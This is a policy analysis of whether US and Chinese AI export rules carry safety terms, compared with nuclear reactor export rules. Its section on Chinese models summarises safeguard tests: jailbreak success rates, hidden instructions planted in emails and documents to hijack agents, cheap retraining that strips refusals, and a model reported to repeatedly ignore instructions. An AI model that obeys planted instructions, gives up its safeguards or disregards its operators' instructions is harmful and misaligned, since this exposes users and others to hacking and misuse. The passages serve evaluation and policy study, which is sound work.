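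The words "or comparable frameworks" also weaken the export view a little. They let a buyer with its own cybersecurity rules have the package built to those rules, so even the one kind of standard that the notice requires can be localized. NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, also publishes an AI Risk Management Framework that covers a system's accuracy, safety and harmful biases. This framework fits the clinic much better, but the notice does not mention it.

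Officials then weigh whether the proposal complies with the programme's rules, whether it could advance the order's goals, its "national security posture", and its cybersecurity. Winter-Levy and Tawil point out that the notice explains these four considerations in fewer than 70 words and never defines "national interest", which the secretary must finally judge.

None of the notice's twelve sections sets a standard for model behaviour, so applicants do not have to submit an evaluation, describe the refusals they trained, attach a usage policy, or say which languages the model was tested in. They usually do not have to name the local companies that will install and maintain the system, although these companies must not come from a country of concern. A local company might write the clinic assistant's instructions and run its filters.

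The Department of Commerce's *FAQs* on the programme give examples of why a proposal might fail, such as a group that cannot confirm its ownership, or a person at a member company who is under criminal investigation over export controls. The examples also include cybersecurity, but not the model's behaviour.

Two parts of these texts can be read more generously. The national security consideration ends with "other risk-mitigation considerations", which an official could cite to ask for an evaluation. Commerce also describes the security layer as whatever supports the "integrity" of the models, and that arguably includes defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its training). Some of the 33 winners may have offered both an evaluation and jailbreak defences, but an application that mentioned neither would still have been complete.

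Diplomats can promote American cars without crash-testing them because a regulator, at home or in the buyer's country, already requires crash tests. A defender of the AI export programme could say that it also exists to promote trade and need not test what it promotes, but a country that buys its first AI medical assistant may have no regulator who knows how to test it.

### What "American values" means in the official texts

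The International Trade Administration advertised American "values" when it opened the call, but the call itself does not mention them and uses the word "value" only to refer to money. Executive Order 14320 does not mention values either.

The AI Action Plan is more specific about American values, which it associates with free speech and with models that give truthful answers instead of promoting a social agenda. It recommends removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It also recommends that CAISI check Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. So the administration sees value in testing how at least Chinese models behave before people in other countries come to rely on them.

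The most detailed statement is in another order that Trump signed on the same day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements. Agencies can enforce these behavioural norms through their contracts.

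The Unbiased AI Principles in Executive Order 14319 apply to models bought by US federal agencies, so they don't legally cover exports to a buyer such as a foreign health ministry. The order itself says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, and neither Executive Order 14320, which created the export program, nor the program's call for proposals refers to it. The order could still affect exports indirectly, because a developer that trains one model for all its customers will export any changes it made to comply.

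Even if the order applied to the clinics, it would settle little. The order's truth-seeking principle would help the nurse who asks about an overdose. What neutrality requires when a fifteen-year-old asks about contraception is much less clear, and the order doesn't address a patient who says she wants to die.

### The Gulf deals

Chip deals are more likely to carry strict conditions, because the Commerce Department can refuse a licence. The largest deals are in the Gulf, where the record begins under President Biden.

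In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The two companies gave assurances to the US and UAE governments in an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which commits them to the secure, trusted and responsible development and use of AI. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts the Biden administration's support for this partnership among its important steps in the region. *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, says the deal inspired the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration issued in January 2025.

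The Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of advanced chips worldwide, along with the weights of the most capable closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises its aim as giving access to buyers "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". The word "safety" rarely appears in American export rules, but the mitigations in this one mainly addressed theft and diversion. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. It then made separate deals with Gulf governments. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that much about those deals was still unknown at the time.

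Official statements since then have been short. In November 2025 the Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the State Department acknowledged G42's progress on a "Regulated Technology Environment", the company's system for showing that it handles American technology securely. Three months later the United States stopped requiring licences for many chip sales to the UAE, under a rule published in full in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026). The deal with Qatar followed in November.

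| Deal | Published conditions | Who monitors | What is unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42's Assurance Agreement (April 2024) | Secure, trusted and responsible development and use of AI | The two companies, with assurances to both governments | The text, including what "responsible" requires and how anyone would check it |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain (November 2025) | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | The requirements, and what the companies report |
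| G42's Regulated Technology Environment (operating by April 2026) | "Demonstrable security compliance" in return for continued access to chips | G42 runs it, and is exploring a "common operating picture" with its US partners | The specification and any audits |
| Rule for the UAE (July 2026) | The recipient and every end user must be on an approved list; general end-use controls still apply | BIS, which has an export control officer in the country | Why each company qualified, and what it promised in return |
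| Deal with Qatar (November 2026) | Rules on physical and remote access; know-your-customer checks | BIS | The agreement itself |

Only the oldest deal in the table mentions responsible AI. This suggests that the newer deals may not cover it, but a press release can omit terms that are in the contract. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the Qatar deal has security requirements "including" those in the table, so there may be others, and one could conceivably be a test of the models. But governments like to advertise reassuring terms. Commerce advertised the access rules and the customer checks, and a promise to test the models would have been an easy answer to critics of the deal. The announcement mentions no such promise, which is some evidence that Commerce did not obtain one. The Assurance Agreement calls for similar caution, because "responsible" may refer to detailed tests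 or to very little.

Before July, a seller needed a licence to export advanced chips to the UAE, and BIS could attach conditions to it. Now a seller needs no licence if the ultimate recipient and all end users are on an approved list, so these sales no longer carry licence conditions. The list includes Emirati government agencies, among them the armed forces, as well as G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, conclude that state-backed companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips and host frontier models without the security conditions that applied to earlier shipments.

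BIS expected the change to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, for goods of all kinds, and to reduce paperwork costs by $950. Officials could have attached conditions, including ones about safety, when reviewing each of those applications.

Leber and colleagues could find no new security commitments from the UAE in return for the relaxed export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent the diversion and misuse of American technology. In return, the United States did get a reaffirmed promise that the UAE would match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres, but nothing it announced would protect a patient who uses an assistant running on the chips. An Emirati health ministry, as a government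 agency, can import the chips without a licence, and the rule does not limit which model it runs on them.

G42 and Core42 are in a less secure position than the ministries because their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep it. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which Leber and colleagues expect would give Washington more oversight. Both here and in the exports programme's 51 percent rule for models, the government uses ownership as a proxy for conduct. That proxy is sensible for guarding against espionage but much weaker for controlling what a model tells patients in Arabic, because an American owner may never test the model in Arabic. G42 has its own safety framework, but no published export term requires one.

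The Qatar deal's division of chips may matter more than its security terms. Through 2028, up to 200,000 chips can go to data centres that US companies operate in Qatar, and up to 100,000 to QAI, the national AI company. Models in the American-run centres may well come with their suppliers' filters and account rules, unless the operator only rents out bare machines. The protections on QAI's chips will depend largely on which models QAI chooses and how it runs them. Commerce's announcement does not mention a standard for either group.

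### The remote-access rule is about who computes

In November 2026 the United States added a condition on remote access that applies in every country. Chinese companies that cannot import advanced chips can rent them in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop such companies from getting around the controls on shipments.

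An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign-owned or foreign-based companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If several data centres share their work over a network, the limit applies to all of them together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work across linked sites.

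The duty continues after delivery, even for an operator that took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

The new rule also appears to close a gap that the July rule for the UAE had opened. Leber and colleagues warned in August that the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres had been set in the licences and so ended with them. The new rule is one of the general end-use controls in export law, which the approved list does not override. A company that supplies G42 without a licence today would need one if it knew that G42 would rent the chips to Chinese customers above the limit. The US therefore seems to have taken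 about four months to restore a norm it cared about.

A health ministry that rented a thousand spare chips to a company in Shanghai could create a US export licensing problem for itself and its supplier. The same rule would not cover the ministry's removal of every safeguard from its clinic assistant.

The same document formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export-control category for model weights. That category was aimed at preventing theft, but it would have required a licence to export the model itself, and officials could in principle have made an evaluation a condition of the licence. The US government can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did with Anthropic's in June, but this is an emergency measure and doesn't create a standing requirement to test models.

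The remote-access rule suggests what an enforceable norm about behaviour might look like. It has a numerical limit, continues to apply after the sale, and binds whoever holds the equipment. A similar rule could require an operator serving more than a certain number of patients to hold a recent test result in the national language. Such a rule would be harder to write than a limit on chips, though the difficulty would be smaller for norms that most governments share.

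### What published evidence would show that safety terms exist

The text of the Assurance Agreement would be the most useful single document, because it is the only one of these deals described as covering responsible AI. The word "responsible" would prove little unless a clause named a test, who runs it, in what language, and which result stops deployment. Governments have a reason to keep the security terms secret, since a description of a data centre's defences could help an attacker. That reason hardly applies to a clause requiring someone to test a medical AI assistant before patients use it, so both governments could publish that part and redact the rest.

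The 33 winning proposals are also worth checking, because some groups may have offered evaluations that nobody required. The notice warns applicants that their submissions may be subject to the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets the public request government records. Officials will probably withhold the commercial details, but even a heavily redacted proposal could show whether the security section covers how the model behaves or only who can log in. The selection criteria for on-demand deals would also be informative, since Commerce wrote them after a year of comments on the programme.

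A record of enforcement would be stronger evidence than any of these. BIS monitors the Gulf buyers but has not published its questions or their answers. If BIS had ever delayed a shipment because a model failed a safety test, or Commerce had rejected a package for that reason, we could be fairly confident that the requirement was real.

The contract between supplier and buyer may also include safety terms that don't involve the US government. A health ministry buying an AI assistant can require an acceptance test in its own language and refuse to pay until the assistant passes. Many countries publish their tenders, so a buyer could make such a term public without waiting for the US government.

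## What comes with Chinese AI exports and how rivalry affects the terms

Supporters of fast American exports warn that disappointed buyers will turn to China and take Chinese norms along with the product. Chinese developers work under detailed rules at home, including tests of how a model answers. Few of those rules apply abroad, but the effects of training a model to comply with them often remain in the weights.

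### How Chinese AI reaches foreign buyers

The easiest way to adopt Chinese AI is to download a model for free. A health ministry could run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), on its own servers without anyone in China knowing. Price also encourages adoption. CAISI (2026) judged another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the American frontier, but cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

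This openness is partly state policy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reports that China's State Council ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The openness may not last. The committees found that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Chinese authorities have also discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A ministry that has already downloaded a model keeps its copy but may not get the next version.

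Huawei offers something closer to a full stack, with its own Ascend chips and a cloud service that has data centres in cities such as Riyadh and Cairo. If a ministry rents from Huawei, the company could run filters and close accounts, as an American cloud company could. But China has few advanced chips to spare for customers abroad.

State cooperation programmes are a third route. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. According to a Xinhua report of 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry promises members easier export terms when they need technology for training, sharing or joint rule-making.

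In May 2025, Malaysia briefly seemed about to get a full Chinese AI stack. Its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend processors by 2026 and have access to a DeepSeek model. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, took this as proof that the stack had arrived. A day later Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without explanation, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

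American pressure is a plausible reason for the reversal. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke American export law. It then softened the announcement to a warning about risks, though Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* notes that the guidance did not change. The deal collapsed before anyone could see whose safety norms it would carry. The DeepSeek half of the plan never depended on the deal, since any Malaysian company could download the model.

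### Which Chinese rules leave China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and bar them from producing content such as incitement to subversion. Services that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

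A technical standard sets out how developers should test for compliance. The 2024 version lists 31 risks and calls for at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a separate set it should answer. The standard includes medical information and psychological counselling among the uses with higher safety needs. So on paper, a Chinese developer has to test a product much like the clinic assistant if it will be used in China. The American call for proposals has no comparable requirement for exporters.

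However, the Interim Measures exclude developers who do not serve the public in mainland China, so nobody has to register or test an assistant for a foreign ministry's clinics. The developer's keyword filters also stay on its own servers, but whatever it trained into the weights goes abroad with the model. In early 2025, DeepSeek's own app would start answering questions about Tiananmen Square and then delete the text, which suggests a filter outside the model. People who ran the downloaded model had no such filter but still got evasive answers.

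Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises about frontier risks, the severe dangers from the most capable models. Zhipu signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic set that December. These promises are not limited to China, but a ministry in another country cannot enforce them.

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows what such promises can achieve. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai had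 trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A ministry that downloaded GLM-5.3 would get the safety training but not the screening and monitoring systems.

### What the tests of Chinese models found

Most published government tests of these models come from CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department. The department also runs the American exports programme, so CAISI is testing products that compete with the ones its parent department promotes.

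The most detailed recent test is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, as a foreign ministry might. It gave the model 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, first plainly, then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten other tasks, which had no overtly malicious framing and involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

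CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it read. None of the public attacks succeeded. Attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model took longer to work on GLM-5.2 than on other open-weight models, but the closed American models resisted them for longer still.

These results look much better than those in NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, where DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The two tests used different questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

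| Model | Tester | Compared with | Result for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.5, other Chinese models | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten exploit-building tasks |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and leading American models, on hacking ability | Did not stop the model from attempting exploits or attacks |
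| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Claude models with safeguards on | Simple techniques got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time; the same attacks failed on Claude |

The American models in CAISI's safeguard tests ran with their suppliers' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only its trained refusals. This is a fair comparison of the products as a ministry would receive them, but it does not show which company trains better refusals. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's hosted service might have given different results. A ministry that wants to hold the weights itself would learn more from a comparison with an American open-weight model, since whoever holds the weights of either model can remove its refusals.

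There are some reasons to trust CAISI despite its position. It published the results that favoured GLM-5.2, and it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing how the model did. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability on narrow tasks to that of Opus 4.6, the same American model CAISI matched it to. But CAISI keeps its safeguard questions private, so nobody in China or in a buyer's country can repeat its safeguard tests.

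The other testers are not neutral either. CAISI produced the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) jointly with UK AISI, the institute of a close American ally. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) comes from Anthropic, which sells a competing model. Japan's AI Safety Institute has no product to sell, but Japan is also an American ally. The institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026) ("The Chinese-made open AI GLM-5.3"). The security firm Irregular reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

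Several testers agree that Chinese open-weight models will help build exploits, but none has an obvious reason to favor China. A similar finding from a country that buys from both sides, such as Brazil or Indonesia, would be more convincing.

A larger problem for the health ministry is that these testers chose to test for dangers that worry their own governments and companies, mainly hacking and pathogens. None of the tests in the table covers the model's responses to a suicidal patient in the national language. CAISI's published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro cover only capability and cost.

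### Perplexity replaces a Chinese norm

CAISI does test one kind of everyday answer, the kind models give to politically sensitive questions, because the White House asked it to. CAISI (2025) scores models by the average share of CCP talking points they agree with in those answers. The committees in Congress share this concern and warn that developers can adapt and rename a Chinese model, and that each product built on it carries "the original model's training and behavior" without disclosing the model's origin.

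Perplexity, an American AI search company, showed in February 2025 that a recipient can change how a Chinese model handles censored topics. It took DeepSeek R1, whose licence permits modification, and had experts list about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. It then collected about 40,000 prompts on those topics in several languages, paired them with factual answers, and trained the model further on these pairs. The company reported that the new version, R1 1776, answered a test set of more than 1,000 sensitive questions without the original's evasions, and that its reasoning scores barely changed.

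This is localization, because Perplexity replaced the Chinese norm with its own view of a factual answer. It also shows that Chinese norms come with Chinese models only by default, and that a company with skilled staff can replace them without asking anyone in China. A health ministry may not have such staff, or may not think to check which norms the model follows.

The change may also be less complete than it seems. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found that a smaller version of R1 1776 resisted censorship at full precision but gave some CCP-aligned refusals again after compression. Compression reduces the hardware a model needs, so a ministry with few chips would probably use it and would need to test the compressed copy.

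Anyone who can retrain a model to discuss Tiananmen can also retrain it to help with hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. It also cites public reports that the hackers who breached several South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used a Chinese security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model.

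### China's draft export controls

In October 2026 China proposed controls of its own. Announcement No. 48, from its ministries of commerce and of science and technology, would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The public comment period closed on 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance.

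The proposed bans include technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government affairs. Technology that uses AI to search for software vulnerabilities would go on the restricted list, so exporters would need a licence.

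For restricted models, the draft's requirements depend largely on how the model is delivered. If a Chinese supplier hosts the model and the ministry's clinics reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface, the controls do not apply. If the supplier installs the model on the ministry's own servers, it needs a licence. It can get one automatically if it deploys the model on its own cloud abroad. Models that are already public are exempt. A company that wants to publish new technology as open source can also get a licence automatically, a process Xinhua describes as close to export on request.

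This makes sense if the aim is to keep valuable technology secret, since a hosted model reveals little and a published one is already public. It makes less sense as a safety policy, because the draft would allow the export of many published weights almost automatically, and these come without the filters that suppliers keep on hosted models.

In its published answers to reporters, the ministry does give safety as a reason, saying that it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The ban on malicious-code technology is a safety measure, because it aims to stop dangerous technology from leaving China. But neither the announcement nor the ministry's answers make a licence depend on whether a model has been evaluated, refuses certain requests or has a filter. The registration rules require details of the exporter, recipient, destination, purpose and price, which is close to what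 American licensing officers want to know about chips.

The ministries' treatment of a successor to GLM-5.3 will show how far the controls address misuse. A general-purpose model that can build exploits might count as banned technology, restricted technology, or neither. If Z.ai could still publish such a model with weak refusals, the controls would do little about the misuse that the ministry describes.

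### Whether competition loosens the terms

There is no clear public case of a buyer getting the Americans to drop a condition by telling them that Huawei sets fewer, although this is a common worry. The relaxation for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026 comes closest, but officials did not give a Chinese bid as a reason for it.

In the UAE and Malaysia, however, rivalry with China seems to have made Washington stricter, at least for a time. G42, the Emirati company, began cutting its ties to Chinese hardware suppliers in 2023, before Microsoft invested in it. Malaysia's tentative dealings with Huawei won it no visible concession, and the US rule of November 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips going there. The stricter terms concerned Chinese equipment and diverted chips, so these cases offer little evidence about the safety of models.

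The Anthropic order of June 2026 is harder to interpret. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days later. Invezz's *China's GLM-5.2 explained* (2026) quotes the company's founder, Jie Tang, as saying that the path to advanced AI "must never be enclosed by high walls". SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that Niels Provos, a security researcher, and Saif Khan, who helped design earlier export controls, argue that restricting American models without a plan for comparable open ones hands distribution to Beijing. But when Washington lifted the restriction, foreigners regained access on stricter safety terms. The Chinese alternative may have shortened the ban, but it did not visibly weaken the safety terms.

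Rivalry probably does more damage when buyers avoid negotiation than when they bargain. A ministry that dislikes an American usage policy can download a Chinese model without negotiating with anyone. Comparing contracts would not show this effect, because no clause gets weaker. The House Homeland Security Committee found that cost, customization and near-frontier performance drive American companies' use of Chinese models, and customization includes the freedom to change what the supplier trained. AP (2026) also reports that Chinese models are gaining ground in the United States. If companies with large engineering teams choose models for these reasons, a health ministry with a small budget is unlikely to choose very differently.

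The committees want the United States to respond by building a competitive open-weight alternative. This would give buyers another choice of supplier, but it could also spread the problem, because more American companies would deliver models in the form they control least. The effect on safety would depend on whether those companies supplied filters and tests that a foreign government ministry could run itself.

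Safety sometimes helps to sell a product. Z.ai advertised its delay and its layers of protection, and OpenAI describes the American stack as "safety-aligned". But this advertising shows only that suppliers think customers like to hear about safety. A public tender would be better evidence if the buyer scored bids on a safety test in its own language and paid more for the bid that did best.

Showing that rivalry weakens safety terms through bargaining would require two dated drafts of the same contract or licence, one from before a Chinese offer and one from after, with a safety condition missing from the second. Comparing chip contracts with model contracts would also help. Buyers can get Chinese models far more easily than Chinese chips, so bargaining over safety should appear first in model contracts. But a buyer can only bargain away a safety condition that was in the first draft, and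 the published American and Chinese export terms contain almost none.

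## Nuclear reactor exports and the split between non-proliferation and safety

The United States attaches strict conditions, some of them permanent, to the reactors its companies sell abroad. These conditions are meant to stop the buyer from making a bomb. The buyer is almost entirely responsible for preventing a meltdown, and an American court has held that this division of responsibility is lawful.

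Nuclear *safeguards* are inspections and accounting that verify nobody has diverted material to weapons, while nuclear *safety* means preventing accidents. A plant could pass every safeguards inspection and still have a cooling system that would fail in an earthquake.

### How a 123 agreement works

An American company cannot export a reactor or its fuel until the US government has an agreement with the buyer's government under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress, set out the conditions that the law requires. In short, a buyer without nuclear weapons must accept that:

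1. safeguards on whatever it receives continue in perpetuity;
2. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards cover all its nuclear material, including material from other suppliers;
3. nothing it receives goes to explosive or other military use;
4. the United States may demand everything back if the buyer detonates a device or abandons its safeguards agreement;
5. nobody passes the material on without US consent;
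6. it keeps the material physically secure;
7. it gets US approval before enriching or reprocessing the material;
8. it gets US approval before storing plutonium or highly enriched uranium;
9. the same terms apply to anything it builds with sensitive technology from the deal.

The condition on physical security concerns thieves and saboteurs. None of the nine asks whether the reactor is safe to run.

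Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Either can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so the United States keeps a veto over both. The veto extends to any material that passes through a plant containing American technology, so a buyer who puts Russian fuel in an American reactor still needs US permission to reprocess it. The United States can also consent in advance, as it did in 1988 when it gave Japan thirty years' permission to send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. India got consent on the condition that it first build a new reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards.

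A state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check that none has gone missing. These checks reveal little about material that the state has hidden. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) describes how the discovery of secret weapons work in Iraq and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. The protocol lets inspectors visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as a centrifuge workshop, and investigate suspicions about undeclared sites. By September 2026, 146 countries had an Additional Protocol in force, though Section 123 does not require one.

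Congress has 90 days of session to review an agreement, which then takes effect unless Congress passes a law to stop it. The president can exempt a buyer from any of the nine conditions, but the agreement then takes effect only if Congress votes for it. Relaxing the legal minimum is therefore much harder than signing an agreement that meets it.

### The Philippine reactor

In 1974 the Philippine government agreed to buy a 620-megawatt reactor from Westinghouse for Napot Point, in Bataan province. The US Export-Import Bank authorized more than $600 million in loans and guarantees. The area is prone to earthquakes, and the site was about twelve miles from one large American base and forty from another, which together housed 32,000 service members.

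On 6 May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors and licenses nuclear exports, approved the sale. It also said that in such cases it would consider only effects on US territory and on the "global commons", such as the high seas. It would not assess the reactor's possible effects on Filipinos, and it chose not to examine the risk to the American bases either. The following March, Judges Wilkey and Robinson of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld both orders in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1981).

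The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued mainly on legal grounds that American statutes apply only at home unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and it found no clear instruction to weigh effects inside the recipient country. It added that a fuller review could intrude on Philippine sovereignty, since American officials have no right to insist on visiting a foreign site. Commissioner Gilinsky argued more practically that safety depends mainly on how people operate a reactor and how well they are prepared, so an export licence in Washington could not get to "the heart of the safety issue".

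Commissioner Bradford drew the opposite conclusion from the fact that the United States would have little control over the plant's operation. He argued that the United States should at least advise at the start on the site, the design and the Philippine regulatory programme. He doubted that such a review would often justify refusing a licence, and thought it need not be more intrusive than the reviews that non-proliferation treaties already require.

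The United States requires buyers to admit inspectors indefinitely to account for plutonium, so respect for sovereignty cannot fully explain why it would not study earthquake data. A better explanation is that reactor accidents and nuclear proliferation threaten different people. The commission calculated that even a meltdown in Bataan would have an "extremely small" effect on US territory and the global commons. A new nuclear-armed state could threaten Americans directly.

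In a ruling that allowed the government not to check the safety of exported reactors, Wilkey saw no conflict between exports and safety. He argued that if the United States held back, "less responsible suppliers" would take the business, whereas foreign buyers of American reactors would get American safety standards "built in". The argument for exporting AI is almost word for word the same.

The ruling is narrow. Robinson agreed only with the result, and the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Nuclear Export to Philippines* says the deep split weakened the ruling. *Nuclear power plant licensing*, in the Natural Resources Journal, concludes that it set no precedent against future health and safety reviews.

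The case also divided the Philippines. Multinational Monitor's *Philippines* (1981) lists a Philippine environmental movement among the groups that sued, while the Philippine government, then the dictatorship of Ferdinand Marcos, appeared in support of the licences. The commission therefore left local safety to the Marcos government when it left it to "the recipient nation".

The Philippines did review the plant's safety itself. Marcos halted construction in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a Philippine commission found the design unsafe without changes. Work resumed after Westinghouse agreed to upgrades, and the plant was essentially complete by the mid-1980s, at a cost of more than $2 billion. In 1986, after Marcos fell and a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, President Corazon Aquino's new government decided not to start the plant. It has never produced electricity,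 though the country kept paying for it until 2007. Nobody can say whether an American review would have changed the design, but a review before construction would have been much cheaper than a political decision to abandon the plant after it was built.

### Barakah and the reference-plant licence

When the United Arab Emirates decided to pursue nuclear power in 2008, it had no reactor and no experienced nuclear regulator. In 2009 it set up the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), separate from the state company that would buy the plant. A few months later, in December, it chose a consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast, for about $20 billion.

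Barakah's reactors are copies of Shin-Kori 3 and 4, which the Korean regulator had already licensed for construction. FANR started from the Korean safety review for the parts that were the same and checked those parts against Emirati rules. It concentrated its own work on the differences.

Conditions at Barakah differed considerably from those at Shin-Kori. Gulf seawater is much warmer than Korea's, so the plant needed more cooling capacity, and its ventilation had to cope with sand and dust. Shin-Kori's earthquake and flood hazards could not be used to judge Barakah's. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, FANR asked the buyer to show what it would change, and the buyer added protection against flooding and long power cuts. FANR licensed construction of the first two units in July 2012, about eighteen months after the application.

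Foreigners did much of this work. William Travers, FANR's first director general, had been the most senior staff official at the NRC. While it trained Emiratis, FANR recruited other experienced regulators from abroad, hired foreign consultancies and worked with Korea's nuclear safety institute. It also invited an IAEA team to review it in 2011. This help was not always fully independent, as Lightbridge, an American consultancy, advised both FANR and the company FANR was regulating.

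A buyer who relies on another country's licence also takes on the risk that the licence is flawed. In 2013 Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged test certificates for reactor parts, and control cables at Shin-Kori 3 and 4 failed when engineers retested them. Replacing the cables delayed the plant, which was the reference for Barakah, so Barakah was well into construction before anyone had run a reactor of its design.

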